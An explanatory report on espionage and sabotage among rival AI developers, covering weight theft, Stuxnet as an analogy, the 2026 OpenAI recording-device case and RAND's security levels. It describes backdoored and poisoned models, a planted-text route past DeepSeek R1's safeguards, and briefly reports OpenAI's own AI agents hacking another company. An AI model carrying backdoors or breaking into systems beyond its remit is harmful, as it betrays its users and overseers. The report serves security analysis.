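# Cyber-attacks, Espionage and Sabotage Between Rival AI Developers, and Their Effect on the AI Race

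## How rivals can harm each other's AI projects, and why they might

An AI race is a contest in which developers or states each try to reach a given level of AI capability first. The contestants are a small number of companies, mainly American and Chinese, and the governments with a stake in their success. They compete mostly by speeding up their own work, buying more computer chips, hiring better researchers and training larger models. They can also improve their position by stealing from a rival or damaging its work. A hostile intervention is any act against a rival's AI project without the rival's consent, from reading staff messages to bombing a data centre.

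### What an AI project depends on

A developer makes a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) by running learning algorithms over a vast body of text and other data. This takes thousands of specialised chips and a large, steady supply of electricity. The result is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, that store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

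RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of AI security on model weights because they are the product of everything else a developer pays for. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Spending has grown since those models were trained, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A thief avoids nearly all of this expense. RAND estimates that someone with stolen weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and enough chips to run it, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes).

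The architecture and training methods are harder to guard than the weights. Many engineers need to know them, and they contain little enough information for any one of those engineers to remember and take elsewhere. Weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Much of the training data comes from the public internet, where an outsider can plant text for the next model to learn from, a technique called data poisoning.

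### Espionage and sabotage

Espionage means secretly obtaining a rival's information while leaving its project working. Sabotage means damaging, corrupting or delaying the project, openly or covertly. Every part of an AI project is vulnerable to at least one of these, and most parts are vulnerable to both.

| Part of the project | What a spy could take | What a saboteur could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model | Corrupt them, delete them, or swap in a doctored version |
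| Algorithms and code | Architecture, training methods, results of experiments | Plant bugs that slow or spoil training |
| Training data | The collection itself, and the filters that clean it | Plant poisoned material |
| Staff | Knowledge, passwords, private messages | Bribe or blackmail an insider into tampering |
| Chips | The size and purpose of a computing cluster | Make chips fail more often, attack cooling systems or chip factories |
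| Power and water | Clues to the scale of a project | Attack power plants, or stir up local opposition to new ones |

Espionage mainly speeds up the thief, while sabotage slows the victim. Suppose that one developer leads another by six months. If the follower steals the leader's weights, the two have equally good models immediately. If the follower instead ruins a training run and sets the leader back six months, they draw level only six months later, and the follower has to do all its own work to get there. Sabotage also helps every other competitor, including those that took no part in it and ran no risk. A thief that copies a model still does not know how to build the next one. For that, it needs the victim's methods or people who understand them.

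In practice, espionage and sabotage are harder to separate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle very advanced AI, treats espionage as preparation for sabotage, since an attacker must know what to hit. Its ladder of escalation puts stealing model weights on the same rung as covertly damaging training. That grouping makes sense for ranking how provocative acts are, but less sense for judging their effect on the race, because stealing a model leaves the owner's project intact.

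Rivals can also tamper with a model to make it serve them, rather than to slow its developer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of unauthorised changes to AI models, distinguishes attacks that make a model worse from attacks that make it serve the attacker. An example of the second kind is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes sound software for most customers but subtly insecure software for American government contractors. By continuing to sell the model, its developer would be distributing the attacker's tool. They also distinguish such tampering from theft, which breaches confidentiality, and from outages, which take away availability. These distinctions come from ordinary computer security, and they matter later because victims discover each kind of attack differently.

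Some of the targets are physical. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that train and run military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It also suggests that an adversary could amplify existing local anger at data centres, and at the electrical and water projects that supply them, which would be cheaper than using missiles. The resulting planning dispute might delay a site without any intrusion.

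### Motives

The most obvious motive is to catch up. A developer that has fallen behind can save years and a great deal of money by copying a rival, and a state may want its national companies to succeed in the same way. A firm may also want a rival's methods so that it can sell a cheaper product, whether or not it cares about reaching any particular capability first. Both are motives for espionage. Damaging a competitor makes money only if its customers then switch to the attacker, and they may go elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne also do not expect criminals to be much tempted by tampering with models, because stealing weights or using ordinary ransomware pays better for less effort.

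A developer in the lead has less to gain from stealing its rivals' work and more of its own to protect. It may spy to learn how close its rivals are, and it has some reason to slow them down. Either a company or a state could have this motive, though a company already ahead would find the risk of exposure hard to justify.

The two remaining motives apply mainly to states. The first is fear that a rival will gain a monopoly of power. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state in sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would threaten the survival of every other state, and that the others would not wait for this to happen. They cite earlier examples of such thinking. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's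 nuclear programme. The second motive is fear that the rival will lose control of what it builds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both fears as reasons for states to sabotage one another. A company might sincerely believe that a competitor is reckless, but it has lawful ways to say so, and no government would accept safety as a justification for breaking into the competitor's computers.

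For a state acting on either of these fears, sabotage seems a better choice than espionage, because stealing a dangerous model leaves the danger in place and adds a second holder. An attacker's choice of method is therefore some evidence of its motive, although a state may well want to copy a rival's work first and disrupt it afterwards.

Analysts disagree about how strong the fears are at present. Banerjee and Aarne think deliberate degradation of AI models is unlikely at current capability levels. They argue that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to general AI and that AI is not yet essential to weapons development. They expect that to change, and it could do so without any new method of attack, since both reasons concern how much AI matters to states. Barnett and Scher question whether governments have the political will for sabotage, since destroying data centres would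 be a dramatic escalation and past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. Yet their own examples include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American ones on North Korea's, neither of which took place in a declared war. These precedents suggest that governments are far more reluctant to use open destruction than covert interference.

### Why the law weighs more on companies

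A company that attacks a rival risks prison for its staff and ruinous lawsuits. Several of the leading developers are subject to American law. Under the computer-crime provisions of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, a person who breaks into a computer and takes information for commercial advantage faces up to five years in prison for a first offence. Deliberately damaging a computer with malicious code carries up to ten years if it causes serious harm, which can mean as little as $5,000 of losses in a year. The victim can also sue. The law covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce, so an American firm would also take a legal risk by hacking a Chinese competitor.

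A separate chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* covers trade secrets. An individual who steals one for commercial benefit faces up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. An organisation convicted of the commercial offence can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to the thief, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs the thief avoided. If a court valued a secret at the $78 million reported for GPT-4, the maximum fine would be $234 million. Victims may also be entitled to sue for double damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. Pure sabotage falls more naturally under the computer-crime rules, because the commercial trade-secret offence requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner.

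US computer-crime law does not prohibit lawfully authorised intelligence activity by an American agency, and trade-secret law has a similar exception for otherwise lawful acts of government. Neither exception covers foreign intelligence officers, but they work from countries that are unlikely to extradite them. An employee whom a foreign service recruits inside an AI company lacks this protection and faces prosecution like any other thief. The foreign government may face sanctions, diplomatic damage or retaliation.

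### Attribution

These legal and political penalties apply only after attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne count the risk of being identified among the main restraints on states. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an adversary is more likely to attack infrastructure if it expects to stay anonymous.

An investigator has to know that an attack happened before working out who did it. An outage is obvious at once, even if its cause takes time to find. Theft is harder to notice because the victim's systems keep running, but a thief must gain access and move a very large file, and either step may leave a record. The stolen model may also turn up later in somebody else's product. With covert degradation, the victim may see only a model that performs worse than hoped, which also happens without sabotage. Hendrycks and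 colleagues note that training runs are not deterministic and that their results are hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which helps hide many kinds of attack.

Banerjee and Aarne are more optimistic about detection. Developers test their models on standard benchmarks, and during training they save copies of the model and track its error. If an intruder scrambles some of the weights, the error jumps, and the developer can use the saved copies to find out when it happened. This seems right for crude tampering with a model whose proper performance the developer already knows. But a developer can only forecast how well a new and larger model will perform, and a result slightly below forecast has many innocent explanations. Banerjee and Aarne also leave out of their analysis bugs planted in training software to slow development, though they call these quite plausible. A developer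 that finds such a bug still has to work out whether one of its own staff wrote it by mistake and, if not, who was behind it. A developer disappointed by an honest failure may also wrongly blame a rival.

### Judging a case

To judge how an attack affects a race, it helps to ask who gains from it, what defences it provokes, and whether an agreement could cover it. The winner may not be the attacker, since sabotage also benefits rivals who took no part in it. Defences can slow a developer's own researchers. RAND's recommendations, for example, include cutting the number of people with access to the weights and keeping every copy on a few closely watched systems. Even a failed theft may therefore delay the victim. For an agreement to work, the parties need to be able to tell when someone has broken it. They could fairly easily check a ban on destroying data centres, but the attribution problems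 just described would make it hard to check a ban on quietly spoiling training runs.

The public record documents espionage far better than sabotage of one AI developer by another. RAND lists 38 ways of reaching a model's weights and finds that attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world, though mostly against other kinds of target. It also counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly. The cases it cites involve Meta and the French developer Mistral, and the models ended up online rather than in a single rival's hands. The clearest real example of tampering in Banerjee and Aarne involves a lone security researcher who planted text in public code repositories, which gave users of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a way past its safeguards. He was not a competing developer, and he was not trying to delay anyone. Barnett and Scher list as an open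 research question whether there is any precedent for states sabotaging private companies. Some successful sabotage may have been mistaken for bad luck, but there is no way to tell how much. The firmer evidence about deliberate delay comes from government weapons programmes, above all nuclear ones.

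## Stuxnet: sabotage used to delay a rival's nuclear programme

Stuxnet is malicious software that attacked machinery at Natanz, an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, in the late 2000s. Its makers wanted to slow a rival's programme without the rival noticing, as would a covert saboteur of an AI project. The case is unusually useful because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, was counting Iran's machines throughout, and its counts provide some outside evidence of what the attack achieved.

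Enriched uranium can fuel power stations, which Iran said was its aim, but if enriched much further, it can also be used in bombs. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes Stuxnet mainly to the United States and Israel, though the operation remains classified and much of its history comes from journalists' interviews with officials. By these accounts, President George W. Bush disliked both of his options, which were to support an Israeli air strike on Natanz or to continue negotiations that might fail and would not reassure Israel in the meantime. He asked for a third option, and the US military proposed a cyber operation.

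### How the attack worked

A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it, as a gas, in a tall tube called a rotor. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, came from an old European design and broke often. Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by fitting an unusual protection system to each cascade, a linked group of 164 centrifuges, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a technical study by a specialist in industrial control systems who analysed Stuxnet's code. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the others so that staff could replace it while the cascade kept running. If this made the gas pressure rise, another valve let the excess out.

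The early version of Stuxnet, which existed by 2007, took over the controllers that ran this protection system. Most of the time it let them work normally. When it attacked, it first recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong. It then closed the valves through which gas left the cascade and falsified the pressure measurements so that the relief valves stayed shut. Gas continued to flow in, and the rising pressure strained the rotors. The code monitored the centrifuges and ended the attack before large numbers of them broke.

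A second version, from 2009, attacked the motors instead. In a 15-minute attack, it raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute towards 84,600. About a month later, it slowed them down and brought them back up to speed over 50 minutes, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack. Langner found the replayed readings only in the earlier version, though many accounts attribute them to this one. The later code suspended the controller's normal program, which left the last recorded speeds in its memory. These unchanging readings looked right because rotor speed hardly ever changes.

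Secrecy mattered as much as damage because Iran could replace any equipment it knew was broken. The attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once by letting the pressure keep rising, but Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily, and Iran had a large stock of spares. According to Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*, Langner thinks that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed Iran less than the slow campaign did. While the cause stayed hidden, Iran was installing replacements in a plant still under attack, and Aanonsen says the managers at Natanz blamed human error.

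The second version was less well hidden. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the malware had to arrive on a portable computer or a USB stick. Someone had to carry the first version to the right machine, but the second copied itself from computer to computer, perhaps because the attackers had lost access to the people who could carry it. It spread far beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian anti-virus company found it in 2010.

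### How much damage it did

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows nuclear programmes. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used IAEA inspection reports to infer that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the plant's peak. Officials close to the IAEA told the institute that as many as ten per cent could fail in an ordinary year. Iran therefore seems to have lost at least as many centrifuges in a few months as it would normally lose in a year.

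The code closely matches the IR-1 centrifuge. One attack sequence returns the motors to almost exactly the centrifuge's rated speed, and another is set to bring them close to the speed at which the rotor would fly apart. But Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet only a reasonable explanation for the breakage. They could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that the code searches for. The breakage might also have come from a batch of badly made centrifuges, although that would not explain why they took so long to fail. Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but the head of its nuclear agency said that his staff had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

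The plant's output is harder to reconcile with a serious setback. Production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, around the time of the breakages, and stayed at the higher level for months. But there were signs of trouble, as Iran was using more gas for each kilogram of product and output remained well below what the centrifuges should have been able to produce.

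Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, re-examined the data and concluded that the evidence of damage was circumstantial, that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that the attack may even have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* quotes her as saying that growth might have been faster without Stuxnet but that "there was no setback during that period". She thinks Iran benefited because it became more careful about protecting its plants and because the outside world relaxed, believing the programme was in trouble.

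This is closer to the institute's own view than it sounds. In a 2011 update quoted by Dawn, the institute said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium. Both sides accept that enrichment went on growing, but they disagree about how fast it would have grown without Stuxnet, which inspection reports cannot show. Langner's estimate of a delay of more than two years is the hardest to support, because his own study attributes much of the plant's poor efficiency to unreliable rotors that Iran probably had to run at reduced pressure. It seems safer to conclude that Stuxnet delayed the plant's expansion by a few months.

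### The effort required

Even this modest result took a great deal of work, including several years of planning. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* relays a New York Times report that Israel tested the malware at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. If Natanz was the target, the attackers also knew details of its control equipment that the IAEA did not. The early version depended so heavily on the plant's exact layout that Iran's later changes to its cascades would have made it useless.

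The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in the journal *Security Studies* in 2013 that Stuxnet showed cyberweapons mainly give strong states a small additional advantage over weak ones, because an attack this complex is difficult to carry out. Many people had taken it as proof that cyberweapons would let weak states threaten strong ones. An analysis published by Harvard's Belfer Center likewise found that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders. Langner, however, thinks that the techniques would work against many other plants and that future attackers would not need a state's resources to use them. Both men could be right, because the expensive part of Stuxnet was doing damage for months without the victim realising, and a copycat would start with a published example and may not care about staying hidden.

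### What it did to the contest

Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Growth paused only when Iran agreed in November 2013 to freeze parts of its programme during negotiations, which led to a full nuclear deal in 2015. The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* gives Stuxnet some credit for delaying enrichment until diplomats could reach that deal, but rejects the idea that the malware pushed either side to negotiate. Even the more limited claim is doubtful, because Iran entered the interim agreement with nearly ten times as much enriched uranium as it had before the worst of the breakages.

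Stuxnet may also have gained time by helping to put off an Israeli air strike, an effect that a count of centrifuges would not show. One reason for the operation was to give Israel an alternative to bombing Natanz. Lindsay, in *Age of Deception* (2025), now treats Stuxnet as a form of secret diplomacy, and in a talk at the Hertie School he described it as part of two decades of covert campaigns. Other sabotage was also under way. A foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with power units that Iran had bought in Turkey, and governments had spent years obstructing its purchases of parts, so it is difficult to say how much of any delay was due to Stuxnet alone.

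Iran also learned from the attack. Aanonsen reports that security scholars commonly think cyber defence and offence became important priorities for Iran's security services afterwards. By 2012 Iran was using "wiper" malware, which erases the data on the computers it infects. The timing is consistent with retaliation and imitation, but Iran had many other reasons to build cyber forces. According to an article in War on the Rocks, confident claims that an operation did or did not provoke a backlash deserve scepticism.

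Sabotage offered an alternative to force and negotiation, but Stuxnet at most postponed the choice between them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran, and Natanz was among the targets.

### Centrifuges and training runs

Some proposals for AI rely on the threat of sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, states would use that threat to deter one another from racing for dominance. The sabotage at Natanz offers mixed evidence on whether such proposals would work.

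At Natanz, an attacker could target thousands of centrifuges in one place, all belonging to a single national programme. Frontier AI training needs thousands of chips, which also makes AI projects visible and exposed, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change. But the United States and China already have several leading developers each, so a state that wanted to hold back a whole country would have to penetrate several companies at once and stay hidden in all of them.

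Software is also easier to restore than machinery. A developer that discovers corrupted weights can return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the work since then, which is not possible with a cracked rotor. The amount of work lost depends on how long the corruption went unnoticed, so a saboteur has the same reason to be patient as the attackers at Natanz had. Keeping copies at another site would limit the damage further. Damaged chips may take a long time to replace, because AI developers depend on a few outside factories for the most advanced ones, whereas Iran made its own centrifuges in bulk. The closest equivalent to Stuxnet may therefore be an attack that quietly wears out chips or their cooling systems, rather than one that corrupts a model.

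AI develops faster than Iran's nuclear programme did, so a delay of the same length matters more. Iran had been experimenting with centrifuges for some twenty years, and losing a few months made little difference, but the same loss could decide the race for an AI developer with a six-month lead. However, the faster pace also makes a precise attack harder to prepare. Stuxnet took years of work and risked becoming obsolete even though the plant's equipment changed slowly. AI developers change their chips, code and training methods far more often. The later version of Stuxnet waited about 27 days between attacks so that the damage could build up gradually, and a three-month training run would leave time for only three or four such attacks. An attacker in a hurry would probably have to accept cruder methods and a greater chance of discovery.

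A broken IR-1 centrifuge could have an innocent cause, as can a disappointing training run. But Natanz had thousands of nearly identical machines, and outside analysts noticed something was wrong partly because one block of cascades did so much worse than the block beside it. An AI developer lacks that comparison, but it can rerun part of the training from a saved copy on different machines to see whether the problem comes back, which nobody could do with a broken rotor. It can also take measurements that do not rely on the system it suspects. Langner notes that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again, whatever the screens showed, if they had taken off their ear protection.

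## The listening device at OpenAI, and what keeping rivals out would cost

The first version of Stuxnet depended on someone carrying it into Natanz. Spies can also reach an AI company through an employee, with much simpler equipment. On 30 September 2026, staff at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. On 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

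### The case against Alfozan

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) outlines the complaint. Security cameras recorded him near the conference room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to join meetings there. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder around 28 September.

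Prosecutors say Alfozan came back on 5 October to check the device. That day, security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building containing his identity papers, his wallet and a second, similar recorder, according to RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, a Polish article based on BBC reporting.

Later court filings describe a much larger operation. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article relaying the Financial Times, reports that investigators found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors say he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. According to UA.News' *US prosecutors link former OpenAI employee to Saudi Arabian authorities*, they also say he used AI to transcribe the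 recordings, renamed the files by content and uploaded some to Dropbox. If the dates are right, he began recording weeks before OpenAI found anything, and the company's defences were weaker than the two days between installation and discovery suggest.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to a government memo, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI initiative, and Alfozan replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors also say that, while he was in contact with the minister, he asked Codex, an OpenAI productivity tool, about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company.

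None of this shows that he gave a recording to anyone. In October prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. That is not an accusation of theft, since engineers handle such material in their normal work.

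His lawyers say he is an overly curious tinkerer who meant nothing worse. His Saudi contacts may be innocent, since he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and well known among people who do business between Silicon Valley and the kingdom. Curiosity is a much weaker explanation for 160 hours of recordings, if prosecutors have described them accurately.

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The next day, prosecutors asked the court to reverse the release order. As of 3 December, he was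 free and a judge was due to hear their request, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

Their concern about flight has a precedent. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* describes two former Twitter employees whom prosecutors accused of helping Saudi officials. A jury convicted one in 2022, but the other left the country before prosecutors could charge him. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

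OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings of executive meetings would be most useful to someone negotiating with OpenAI, who could learn what the company wanted from a deal and what it had offered others. A competitor might also learn which products to expect. Saudi Arabia could use both kinds of information, since its officials meet OpenAI and Humain has invested $3 billion in xAI, one of OpenAI's rivals. But a competitor could not build a model from the recordings unless the executives discussed research in unusual detail. Even if the allegations are true, the direct effect on the AI race was probably small.

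### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took material more directly useful for building AI. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. He put the files in a personal account on Google's cloud service.

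While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan wrote in one document that it had experience with Google's platform and that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said Ding had an intern use his Google identity card while he was in China so that he would seem to be at the office.

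In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the more serious offence of stealing them to benefit a foreign government. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, after he had copied the files.

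The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also owes about $189,000. The sentence is far below the ten-year maximum for each count, which suggests that the law deters individual thieves less than the maximum penalty implies. The US government has since sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions can reach companies that an American court cannot, but these came more than three years after the copying.

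It is unclear whether any rival gained much. The trial evidence in these reports concerns pitches to investors, not a working supercomputer. The designs for Google's chips would help only a company that could get similar chips manufactured. The software that coordinates them may be easier to adapt, because any large cluster needs to keep thousands of chips busy and synchronized.

Chhabria is also the judge in Alfozan's case, and he has reportedly questioned holding Alfozan in custody without evidence for a more serious charge. In both prosecutions, investigators quickly identified a suspect but have not proved that a government was behind him. An engineer may take secrets to a foreign employer out of ambition, without anyone having sent him, and from outside this looks much like state espionage.

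If the allegations against Alfozan are true, simple precautions might have stopped both men. OpenAI could have kept unauthorised staff out of the conference room and searched it more often. Google could have blocked or flagged a year of uploads to a personal account. These measures would hardly slow researchers down, but stopping a skilled and patient attacker from reaching the models themselves would slow them more.

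### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker each could probably stop. The team sizes and budgets below are RAND's rough guides to what such an attacker would put into one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Updated software, basic access controls |
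| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Two-step logins, encryption, good commercial security tools |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few people with access, all copies of the weights under central control, checks on insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, close control of suppliers, hardware that protects the weights while in use |
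| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks with very little outgoing data, specially built hardware, software from only the most trusted sources |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL4 and SL5, and the defence changes too. A company can reach the lower levels largely by buying good products and using them properly, but at SL5 it has to assume that the attacker may have tampered with those products.

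Some of what SL5 required did not exist in 2024. Banks and other firms protect their most important encryption keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key on request but never releases it. RAND wanted a similar device for AI that would take in a user's question and send out the model's answer while keeping the weights inside. This is harder than protecting an encryption key because a frontier model's weights are far larger and the model has to serve millions of people quickly. RAND concluded that such a device needed more research before companies could run commercial models at SL5.

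Software is another difficulty, because AI researchers use many outside programs, some of which volunteers maintain in their spare time. Under RAND's SL5, a developer could use only software written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier. Replacing everything else would take years and might introduce new weaknesses, because fewer people would have used and tested the replacements.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether the levels were set correctly. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. This disagreement is hard to settle from experience because a company that knows of no thefts may have missed one. The levels are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting whether a particular attack would succeed.

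They also cover only the theft of weights. Protecting weights at SL5 would not stop someone from recording a conversation about the model, or a rival from training its own model on answers available to any paying customer. Sabotage would also remain possible, because even developers that let little data out must keep bringing in large amounts of outside data for training.

### Where developers stand

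Public commitments have mostly aimed for about the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic, the OpenAI rival that develops Claude, strengthened the protection of its model weights, including by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. It did not claim that this would stop a state that specifically targeted it. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published two months later, asks developers to plan for insiders and for outside attackers who do not work for a state, which corresponds roughly to SL3.

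Reuters reported, in an investigation published in The Indian Express, that three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models in July 2026 to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and read staff discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

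Hacktron's team was much smaller than the group of ten that RAND had in mind for SL3. OpenAI's weights may have been less exposed, since the company says it keeps them outside the main code store and holds much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. A developer may well protect its weights far better than its ideas, although a competitor needs the ideas to build the next model.

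AI has also made loosely guarded information easier to exploit. OpenAI's main code store was so large and tangled that it may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Alfozan allegedly used a company AI tool to look for internal details of Saudi meetings, and other AI tools to turn many hours of audio into labelled transcripts. That work would once have taken a lone spy weeks by hand.

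### Speed against security

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery of the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns about security since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", meaning China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with board members after an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

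OpenAI replies that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defence against insiders, criminals and states. It says its recent actions show that its security programme is working. It has hired a chief information security officer, restricted access to sensitive research and begun regular reviews of its internal tools. According to one person familiar with the matter, the executive now in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026.

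The critics are mostly anonymous, and people who lost an internal argument may remember it as more one-sided than it was. But OpenAI's reply is mainly about what it does now, so their complaint about earlier years could still be true. The reassignment followed the Hacktron break-in and a July incident in which OpenAI's own AI agents hacked another company. It came before anyone found the recorder, so the Alfozan case cannot have caused it. If the figure of a quarter is accurate, OpenAI was giving up a good deal of other engineering work. Moving so many people at once suggests that it thought it had a lot of catching up to do.

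Strict security may harm a lab more by hindering research than by adding to its spending on salaries and equipment. Researchers have to wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools. They cannot discuss a problem with everyone who might help, and they may never hear that another team has already solved it. Fewer of them can work directly with the newest model. They may also have to stop using AI systems that could leak or tamper with their work, and they would lose more by this as those systems do more of the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open culture partly because it attracts good staff and encourages new ideas.

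The access restrictions that security teams want also hinder safety research, because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available to see how it misbehaves. A developer could give safety researchers priority among the few people it admits, but it would still run fewer experiments than an open laboratory of the same size.

### Why one company may spend too little

Some of this reluctance to tighten security is reasonable, since a company that slows down too much can lose its lead without any theft. But the company bears all of the loss from a delay and only part of the loss from a theft. A stolen model might help a foreign military or reach criminals, and the developer's country or the wider public would suffer most of that harm.

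Suppose an American developer is two months ahead of an American competitor and twelve months ahead of a Chinese one. Strong security would slow the developer by three months, but without that security the Chinese company will probably steal its model. The delay would put the developer one month behind its American competitor, so it may prefer to risk the theft, particularly if the Chinese company sells to different customers. The American government may not mind much which American company leads, but it would not want a theft to erase the country's twelve-month lead.

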